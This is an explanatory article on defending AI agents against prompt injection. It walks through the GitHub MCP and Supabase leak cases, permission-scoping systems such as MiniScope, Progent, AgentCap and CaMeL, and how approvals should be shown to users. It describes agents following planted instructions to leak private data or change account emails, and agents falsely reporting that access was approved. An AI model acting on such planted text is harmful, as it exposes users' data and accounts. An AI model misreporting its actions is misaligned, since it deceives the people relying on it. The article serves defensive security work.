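Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) showed how an agent using GitHub's MCP server, which connects models to the code-hosting service, could leak data from private repositories. A developer with one public and one private repository asked the agent to work on the public one, where anyone can file an issue. A stranger's issue asked for information about the developer's other repositories. The agent treated this request as part of its task, read the private repository and published what it found.

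The GitHub MCP server had no bug, according to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, but it worked through the user's account and could reach everything the user could. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. With a token limited to the public repository, the agent could not have read the private data, so the malicious GitHub issue could not have made it leak any.

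In August 2025, GitHub began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for passwords, tokens and other secrets on the hosted version of its server (GitHub, 2025). This closes one common route for stolen credentials, but the scanner doesn't look for other confidential information, such as a description of an unreleased product. Users who want to protect that kind of information still need an access token with narrower permissions.

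The security company General Analysis published a similar demonstration in mid-2025 with Supabase, a database service built on PostgreSQL. It created a support system with made-up data, in which row-level security kept support staff out of sensitive tables. A developer asked a coding assistant to show the latest support tickets. The assistant connected to the database with Supabase's service role, which bypasses row-level security. One customer's ticket contained instructions for the assistant, and the assistant followed them, reading a private table of access tokens and copying its contents into the ticket, where the customer could see them.

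Supabase recommended connecting the assistant in read-only mode and limiting it to one project. It also added a warning to query results against following instructions inside them. Read-only mode would have stopped the assistant from writing to the ticket, but not from reading the tokens and perhaps revealing them through another tool. The warning works only if the model obeys it. A credential limited to the ticket tables would have prevented the assistant from reading the tokens, whatever the model did.

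### MiniScope: finding the smallest set of permissions

Choosing a narrow credential by hand is harder when a service offers dozens of overlapping permissions. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates which OAuth scopes an agent needs for a planned series of calls. The system works in five steps.

1. It reads each service's documentation to find which scopes allow which operations. If one scope's operations are a subset of another's, it treats the first as the narrower permission.
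2. The agent's model turns the user's request into a plan of tool calls.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan, keeping any the user has already granted.
4. The user approves each new scope once, for the session or permanently, or refuses it.
5. A checker blocks any call outside the granted scopes. It attaches the user's real credential to permitted calls, so the agent never sees it.

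Let xᵥ be 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and let Cᵢ be the set of scopes that permit call i. The solver minimises

Σ cost(v) · xᵥ

on condition that, for every call i in the plan,

Σ xᵥ ≥ 1, summed over the scopes v in Cᵢ.

The solver minimises a total based on how many operations each scope allows. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a higher total. Suppose a plan has three calls, each with its own scope that allows five operations, while one shared scope covers all three calls and allows eight. The three separate scopes total 15 and the shared one totals 8, so the solver chooses the shared scope. This problem is common in Google Calendar, where 24 of the 37 operations can be reached through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

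Adding up the number of operations in each scope can also lead the solver to choose the broader option. If four operations appear in all three separate scopes, those scopes allow only seven different operations, one fewer than the shared scope. The sum is still 15 because it counts those four three times. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows a related problem, that there may be no single smallest set of permissions. One set might let the agent read calendar settings and another let it see colleagues' free time, with neither contained in the other. Which privacy risk the system takes then depends on the formula used to score the sets.

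Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, with requests written by a language model. They also asked five models to choose the scopes directly. The three commercial models chose the minimum scopes for 70–83% of requests, and the two open models did so for 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. It also found six ChatGPT and Claude connectors that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes covering 50 operations, including deletion, when scopes covering 32 were enough.

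MiniScope's evaluation measured the size of the permissions, the delay and the number of approvals, but not how many attacks succeed. MiniScope can expose an attack that needs a new scope. For example, if the user asked for a summary of an email and the agent requests permission to delete messages, the user has a reason to refuse. But once the user has granted permission to send email, MiniScope lets the agent send a message to any recipient.

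### Progent: a policy for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts the arguments an agent can pass to its tools, as well as the tools it can use. A language model drafts rules that allow particular calls, based on the user's request and the list of tools. Ordinary code then checks every call against those rules and blocks any call they don't allow. The model can revise the rules as the agent learns more, but a solver compares each revision with the previous version.

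If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other revision needs approval. Even swapping one permitted recipient for another counts as an expansion, because the new policy allows a call that the old one didn't.

Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a certain email. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the drafting model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. This expands the policy, so it needs approval. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that recipient, and the change takes effect at once. If planted text in another email then leads the model to propose a tool for forwarding the inbox, the solver detects a second expansion,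 which the user can refuse.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the drafting model. They approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. Without Progent, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, and with it only 1.0% did. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. When the initial policy was frozen, 2.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, none did. Only 6% of the revisions were expansions.

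Shi and colleagues report little loss of usefulness, but later tests had mixed results. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent with GPT-4o and found that the agent completed 59.6% of tasks under attack, compared with 73.6% without protection. The rules the model drafted often permitted too narrow a range of argument values, so they blocked legitimate calls. *Bounded Agents* (2026) used hand-written Progent policies with Claude Haiku 4.5 and reported no successful attacks. Its agent completed about 60% of banking tasks and 89% of office tasks under attack. The quality of the rules seems to matter at least as much as the software that enforces them.

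### AgentCap and the authority left open

AgentCap, the system by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, has developers write the policy before the agent runs. Part of its rule for sending money reads:

```
grant send_money {
  intent: [pay_bill, send_payment]
  requires: [get_balance]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [recipient]
}
```

The agent must state one of two purposes and must already have permission to check the balance. It can then make one call within 30 seconds. Because the model writes the stated purpose, that line is weak evidence of what the user wants. The last line gives more protection because it makes the gate refuse a recipient that appears only in untrusted text, such as a planted transaction note, while still accepting one the user named.

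With GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced successful attacks from 33.2% to zero. The agent completed 75.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 75.7% without protection, but its success on tasks without an attack fell by 7.2 percentage points. With GPT-4o, 5.1% of attacks still succeeded. Some of the successful attacks used arguments that the policy hadn't restricted or fields it hadn't marked as untrusted. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence.

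AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after a refused call. The banking rule requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so under the default settings one refusal would lower the score to 0.56 and block payments. Each normal action then closes 1% of the remaining gap to a perfect score, so the agent would need 79 of them before it could send money again. A bank would probably want a more lenient rule, since an honest customer's agent can make mistakes.

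A low attack rate doesn't show how much unnecessary authority remains, because an agent that ignores the planted text never tests the limits. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, tested the limits directly. They took AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, generated thousands of calls that those tasks didn't need, and recorded which ones each defence would allow. They weighted the calls by possible harm, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible payment. If w(c) is the weight of call c, the score is

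Σ w(c) over the unneeded calls allowed ÷ Σ w(c) over all unneeded calls.

The table shows three of their five defences and two reference points. The three defences all use Claude Sonnet 5 to make or draft the decisions. AC4A writes one policy per task, and Claude Code's Auto mode has a model judge each call.

| Limit on the agent | Unneeded authority left open | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
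|---|---|---|
| List of the tools each task needs | 35.5% | not tested |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | −3.4 points |
| AC4A | 11.1% | −35.1 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | none |
| Exact calls from the benchmark's solutions | 0.2% | not tested |

The list of tools leaves so much open because a task that updates a rent payment and an attack that redirects another payment use the same tool. Progent and AC4A left similar amounts of authority open, but AC4A blocked far more legitimate work. Progent's figure counts each call once, at the earliest point in the task where it could occur. When measured throughout the task, as Progent would run in practice, the figure fell to 3.4% because the policy narrowed as the agent worked.

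These percentages depend partly on the researchers' judgement. AgentDojo's own checks confirmed 27% of the labels, and the rest came from fixed rules the researchers wrote. Auto mode's figure also covers fewer calls, because its agent didn't make every call the researchers requested. The difference between the list of tools and the exact calls is still far too large for these details to explain.

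### When the needs are unknown in advance

The main objection to least privilege is that an agent is useful because nobody has to plan every step. In Progent's example, the need for Slack became clear only after the agent had read the email. Developers often respond by giving an agent every tool its role might require, a practice Noyan observes in business software in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*.

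A developer can instead set a limit on the agent's permissions early and adjust them within it. Noyan proposes combining a maximum for each role, a classifier that identifies the current task, and a list of forbidden combinations. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent whose maximum permissions are fixed before it reads any text from the repository, so planted text can't influence them. In the shop, the agent might start with order lookups and get the refund tool only when a customer asks for a refund, but it would never get a tool that changes prices.

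This approach works less well for unfamiliar tasks. *ActGov* (2026) generated policies from one benchmark's tasks and applied them to another's. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed far fewer tasks because the policies blocked so many actions. A company can reduce the problem by basing permissions on its own common requests and sending unusual requests to a person.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, prove that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action, and conclude that fixed permissions can't govern agents safely. But the proof is about predicting attempts, and a permission check can refuse a forbidden call when the agent makes it, without having predicted it. Their better argument is that a permitted action can still be harmful. An agent allowed to read email so that it can summarise meeting notes can also look for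 password-reset links. Limiting which records and fields the agent can access reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

### Permission fatigue

If an agent keeps asking for permission, people may stop reading the requests. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers behind the GitHub demonstration suspected many users choose "always allow". Those users get no warning when the agent accesses a private repository.

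In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of three months of Gmail requests from several types of user, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests. For 500 requests, that would be 90 to 300 prompts, or roughly one to three a day. For a simulated security-conscious user, MiniScope produced a quarter as many prompts as a system that asked about each operation separately. The simulation doesn't measure how carefully a real person would read the prompts after seeing a couple of hundred of them.

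If a MiniScope user approves everything, the agent gets every scope in its plan, including any added by planted text. Progent kept the attack success rate to 1.0% even with automatic approval, because the model drafting the permissions rarely proposed the one an attacker needed. This protection depends on the model not following planted text, so it is weaker than a fixed limit.

Developers can also avoid many approval prompts. The shop's customer doesn't need to approve an order lookup when code restricts it to their own orders. A refund within the shop's rules needs at most one prompt, which should state the item, the amount and the card instead of requesting access to a "payments" scope. Users are more likely to pay attention to an unusual prompt when they see fewer routine ones.

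### The cost of narrow tools

Narrow tools can make an agent less useful, but the size of the loss varies widely. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, Progent caused no loss with Claude Sonnet 5 and a loss of 5.2 percentage points with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while AC4A caused losses of 35.1 and 46.4 points. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend judging such systems by wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

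Some jobs need a general tool. An analyst who wants to know why sales fell in March can't list every query beforehand, and a fixed `get_order` wouldn't help. The shop can give the analyst's agent `run_sql` on a read-only copy of the database without names, addresses or payment details. It can also limit how long each query runs. The agent can combine tables freely, but it can't contact a customer, issue a refund or send the results outside the company. The customer-service agent keeps its narrow tools because its users have no reason to write database queries.

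## When the right user's session carries someone else's instruction

Customer 17 logs in to the shop, uploads a PDF about a product warranty and asks the agent to summarise it. The PDF contains a planted instruction to change the email address on the customer's account. The model follows it and calls `update_email` with the new address, and the runtime adds customer number 17 from trusted context. Later, a stranger requests a password reset for the account, and the shop sends the code to the stranger's mailbox.

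The engineer Nik Kale describes a similar case in SC Media's *After the identity fix*. Every tool call passes its checks, although nobody asked for the change. Customer 17's call would pass all of these:

| Check | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Has customer 17 logged in? | Yes |
| Ownership check | Does the account belong to customer 17? | Yes |
| Schema | Is the new value a valid email address? | Yes |
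| Delegated token | May this agent change contact details for this customer? | Yes |
| Policy gate | May customers change their own address through the agent? | Yes |

All five answers are correct. Even the recovery rule that would have stopped the Instagram takeovers no longer helps, because it sends the code to the contact on file, which the planted text has changed.

Whoever wrote the PDF has no permission to change the address, but the shop has no record of that person. It can check only the permissions of customer 17, who is allowed to change it.

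### Whose instruction was it?

Siu and colleagues list four properties that a secure action must have. The address change satisfies data isolation, which requires an action to respect permissions. It fails source authorisation, which requires the instruction to come from an authenticated source, because this instruction came from a PDF. It also fails action alignment, which requires the action to serve the task, because a new email address does nothing for a summary. The fourth property, task alignment, requires the agent to pursue only objectives that the user has authorised.

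*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) similarly requires that every action trace back to an authenticated user's instruction. The runtime receives only the finished call, so it is difficult to find out which instruction the model followed. Siu and colleagues treat perfect attribution as an ideal that real systems can only approximate.

Kale suggests avoiding the question by recording the request before the model acts. Ordinary code would sign a record of the user's request and the operation it calls for, and each tool would reject any other operation. For customer 17, the record would permit only a summary, so `update_email` would not run. However, somebody still has to turn free text into a permitted operation. The record also needs to cover the arguments, because if the customer had asked for a new email address, planted text could swap in a different one and the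 operation would still match.

### Browser agents that approve access

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) measured this failure in browser agents. They act in a session where the user has already logged in, so websites treat their clicks as the user's own.

Hossen studied two actions that give outsiders lasting access. One was approving another program's request to use an account. The other was registering a webhook, which is a web address to which a service sends an account's events from then on. Hossen defines what a task authorises as a set of exact permissions, called its authority envelope. An approval is identified by the program, the account and the scope of access, and a webhook by its address. If E(T) is the envelope of task T, an action with details a is unauthorised when

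a ∉ E(T).

A user who asks an agent for a summary hasn't authorised it to change where the account's billing events are sent. Nor has a user who asks it to finish the setup tasks in a guide, because they have delegated the work without choosing that destination.

The tests ran in June 2026 on an imitation website, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 controlling a browser through an open-source framework. In one scenario, the user wanted a summary of a page about billing exports. A short note on the page presented an access approval as a routine step in the work, without telling the agent to disregard its task. In the other scenario, a setup guide gave an outside address for the webhook.

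| Condition | Runs in which the action went through |
|---|---|
| Planted note, no defence | 73 of 73 |
| Harmless note | 0 of 92 |
| Planted note, warning in the prompt (Haiku, access approvals only) | 7 of 10 |
| Planted note, check by the service | 0 of 70 |
| Task named the action, check by the service | 73 of 73 |

The warning told the model that only the user's task, not page text, could authorise an approval. With the same warning, only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded on another version of the pages, which labelled the planted note as untrusted and used standard consent wording. The samples are small, but a developer who tested only on the labelled pages would have greatly overestimated the warning's strength.

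The service's check compared each request with the envelope, which the server had received before the agent read any page. In another test, the task named one account and the page contained a request for access to a different one. Haiku submitted that request in all five runs, and the service refused it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and submitted nothing in eight runs. A check on the program's name alone would have let Haiku's requests through.

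The 70 refusals follow from the design, since the envelope was empty and every request had to pass the check. The more informative result is that the agents still sent the forbidden request in all 70 runs, often more than once. The check also depended on a correct envelope. The code that derived envelopes from tasks recognised only two forms of request and treated everything else as authorising nothing. A real service would need a signal that an agent is using the session, and would need to receive the envelope through a channel that web pages can't write to.

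The 100% success rate also applies to a direct, visible note. A less direct note in small print worked in 4 of 10 runs on Haiku and in none on the older gpt-5.4.

### Joining a name to its authority

Hossen's check compares what a page names with what the user authorised. Hardy wanted to remove the need for such comparisons by combining an object's name with the authority to use it. Under his remedy, Tymshare's compiler would have held one capability for the statistics file, and the user would have supplied another for the debugging output instead of typing a file name. A user without a capability for the billing file would have had no way to name it.

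Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this property "no designation without authority" and argue that access lists can't provide it. An access list belongs to a resource and records who may use it, so a program needs a separate way to name the resource, such as a file name. Anyone can write a file name, just as anyone can type an order number. The random order codes described earlier are closer to capabilities, because the server gives each customer codes only for their own orders.

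Miller and colleagues also argue, against a common objection, that an owner can withdraw a capability after handing it out. The owner can hand out a reference to an intermediary that passes requests on, and later switch the intermediary off.

But capabilities alone would not have protected customer 17's address. Whoever wrote the PDF has no capability for the account but doesn't need one, because the agent already holds one and the planted text only has to influence how the agent uses it.

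In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk use a small model programming language to prove that capabilities stop attacks that hand the deputy a reference the attacker couldn't use directly, but not every attack in which the choice of object is implicit. Restrictions on programs can prevent the remaining attacks, but they make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Tracking where each value came from prevents these attacks with fewer restrictions.

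While the agent summarises the PDF for customer 17, the shop could give it only the capability to read that file. The system then has to determine from the request which capabilities the agent needs. If a later task requires `update_email`, the system also has to track where the new address came from.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, addresses both problems. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it builds on Willison's own earlier proposal to divide an agent between two models. The model that plans and can use tools never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a second model that has no tools.

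For customer 17's request, CaMeL would work as follows.

1. The planning model receives the request and descriptions of the tools, but not the PDF. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and stores each tool's result in a variable. The planning model never sees the results.
3. When the program needs something from the PDF, the reading model extracts it.
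4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with who may read it. A value computed from the PDF keeps the PDF's label.
5. Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks the labels on its arguments against a policy. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

The program for the summary might be:

```python
doc = read_upload("warranty.pdf")
summary = reading_model("Summarise this", doc)
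show_user(summary)
```

Nothing in the PDF can add a call to `update_email`, because the planning model finishes writing the program before the file is opened. This property is called control-flow integrity, but it doesn't stop the planted text from making the summary wrong.

The labels become necessary when the user does want an action. Suppose customer 17 asks the agent to change the account's email address to the one in a letter:

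```python
letter = read_upload("letter.pdf")
address = reading_model("Find the new address", letter)
update_email(address)
```

The call is now part of the plan, but planted text in the letter could make the reading model return the wrong address. Willison's original two-model design had this weakness. In CaMeL, `address` carries the letter's label, so a policy can require the customer's approval for any address the customer didn't type.

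### Results since 2025

According to Willison, the 2025 paper reported that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Willison considered CaMeL the first convincing defence because it doesn't rely on another model to detect attacks. Willison argues that catching 99% of attacks isn't good enough, because attackers will search for the other 1%.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this argument by rewriting planted text until it got past each defence. The PIGuard filter had blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced ordinary usefulness the most on four of the five models, most of which were small or inexpensive.

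In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave CaMeL to every agent in a system where one agent delegated work to others. On a benchmark of professional tasks, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's results before it has seen any, so the researchers also had to describe the format of every result in advance.

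On Peters-Gill and colleagues' extension of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, but it completed the unauthorised action in all 18 of Hossen's undefended attack runs. Hossen's note presented the action as part of the work, which may be why the attack succeeded. A perfect score on one set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model needs no protection, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion.

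The remaining 0.2% came from messages between agents. In one demonstration, the user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague. The main agent copied text from a database into its message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instruction. The copied text included a planted request, so the notification agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent had followed its own plan correctly.

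To fix this, the researchers separated instructions from data in messages between agents, and made the interpreter block any instruction that depended on a tool's result. No attack then succeeded on any of the five models. The share of tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

### When the plan has branches

A fixed plan gives less protection when it contains several possible paths. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes branches for situations that might arise, such as a cookie notice that needs closing. An attacker can't add a new action, but can make an advertisement look like a cookie notice so that the agent follows a branch that clicks on it. Foerster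 and colleagues call this branch steering.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested the adapted system on 74 attacks designed to exploit this weakness, and 65 succeeded. Against an ordinary agent without a fixed plan, 67 succeeded. The adapted system didn't use CaMeL's policies on data, because the same click can open a preview or confirm a payment, and a policy on clicks can't allow one and block the other. The result therefore shows the weakness of a fixed plan alone, not of CaMeL with well-written policies.

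Zingrillo and colleagues' system, COBRA, limits which websites, operations and values each branch may use, and checks the resulting web requests instead of the clicks. It blocked all 199 attack cases in their benchmark and blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 ordinary cases. When a request lacked an important value, such as a delivery address, COBRA usually asked the user for it instead of taking it from the screen.

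COBRA's limits also come from a model, which can make mistakes. The researchers annotated 30 cases by hand, and the generated limits were right in 28, too strict in one and too loose in one. Planning without seeing the screen also lowered the completion rate. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of 361 computer tasks as an ordinary agent, but only 38.8% when it did both the planning and the reading in COBRA.

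Some requests, such as asking an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, require it to follow instructions in a document, so the planner can't know the actions in advance. Ma and colleagues found these requests the most vulnerable. Without a defence, standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user left the action open, compared with 43.3–63.9% for more precise requests. Progent kept the rate for such tasks at or below 11%, partly because it often permitted only tools that read data, a safe restriction that also stops the agent from completing the to-do list.

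### What an approval must show

The shop can also ask customer 17 whether to change the address. A vague question about updating the account might still get a yes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that an approval request restate what the user wanted, apply to one exact action and show the combined consequence of the agent's steps. A change of address and a password reset may each look routine, but together they hand over the account. The shop's prompt could read:

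```
You asked for:   a summary of warranty.pdf
Proposed change: your account's email address
From:            customer17@example.com
To:              support@example.net
Source:          warranty.pdf
Effect:          password-reset codes will go
                 to the new address
```

Code should fill in these lines from the original request, the account record and the waiting call. If the model wrote the prompt, planted text could make the model describe the change as a step in registering the warranty. The source line needs origin labels like CaMeL's. Without them, the shop can at least search the customer's messages for the new address and show a warning if the customer never typed it.

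The approval must then apply to that call and no other.

1. The runtime stores the exact call, including the customer number and the new address, and pauses it.
2. Code displays the details on a page that the agent can't control.
3. If the customer agrees, the server records an approval for that call, in that session, for a few minutes.
4. Before the tool runs, the runtime compares the call with the stored version and refuses it if anything has changed.
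5. The runtime marks the approval as used and runs the call.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate of this kind, which checks the evidence for each protected argument and uses up the permission before the action runs. Without the comparison in step 4, the model could send a different address from the one the customer approved, and without step 5, one approval could cover a second change. Hossen cites other research on similar failures, in which a person approved a summary that didn't match what ran, or the software attached an approval to a different operation.

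Kale proposes splitting risky actions into two tool calls, one that drafts the change and another that commits it after checking for a recent draft. Kale makes human approval optional, but without it the second call adds little protection, because planted text that makes a model draft a change can also make it commit the change.

### Why the model's report is not an approval

A tool that accepts `confirmed=true` from the model has the same flaw as a password-reset tool that accepts `verified=true`. Even a real "yes" in the chat is weak evidence, because the model determines what the customer was agreeing to.

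Hossen's tests show that the model's account can be unreliable. In 2 of the 53 runs in which the service blocked an access approval, the agent said in its final answer that someone had approved the access. In 49 others, it advised the user to approve it, usually in the planted note's words. A user who followed that advice would give genuine approval to an outsider's request. The service should therefore report its decision directly to the user, and its approval page should show where the request came from.

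A browser agent can also press the approval button itself, as it did in Hossen's undefended runs. The service can make this harder by requiring a password or a confirmation on the user's phone, if the agent can't use either. Hossen's imitation service required neither, so the experiment doesn't show how well either would work.

People tend to stop reading prompts when they see them often, so the shop should save prompts for actions such as redirecting recovery codes or sending money to a new recipient.

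### What identity checks and capabilities need from each other

An ownership check determines whether customer 17 may change a record, while a fixed plan with origin labels determines whether the change came from that customer's request. The table shows how often one works when the other fails.

| Situation | Ownership check | Fixed plan and origin labels |
|---|---|---|
| The customer types a stranger's order number | Refuses | Allow |
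| Planted text requests an address change during a summary | Allows | Prevent |
| The customer asks for a change, and a letter supplies a false address | Allows | Refuse or ask the customer |
| The planner picks the wrong one of the customer's own orders | Allows | Allow |

CaMeL treats what the user types as trusted. If customer 17 asks for order 2093, the number carries the user's label and the plan includes the lookup, so the ownership check has to stop it. CaMeL also treats whoever is in the session as the user, so a thief with a stolen login gets a plan that carries out the thief's request. Capabilities have a similar dependency, because somebody has to decide who receives them, and for a shop's customers that decision normally depends on the login.

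Identity checks need to be combined with some evidence that a permitted action serves the user's request. Delegated tokens provide part of that evidence when the runtime issues them for one task. The agent could have changed the address with a token for everything customer 17 may do, but not with one for reading the PDF.

*Authority Is Not a String* combines the two approaches. Its coding agent still refers to files by name, but the system checks a table before every tool call to see which named files each principal may use. The paper doesn't call this a true capability system, because names and permissions remain separate. This design fits existing tools more easily, but it fails if a developer forgets a check.

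Hardy wrote that systems which added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes lost more from the combined disadvantages than they gained from the combined advantages, and he wanted capabilities to be the foundation. That was a reasonable aim for a new operating system, but few organisations can replace their database, login system and payment service to suit an agent.

A shop can still apply the idea to its riskiest actions. It can keep the ownership check in every tool and give the agent no tools that change data while it summarises documents. For a change of email address, the agent can send the customer to a form on the shop's site, where the customer types the new address and confirms it with a password. The form uses the session to identify the account, and neither the model nor the PDF supplies the address.
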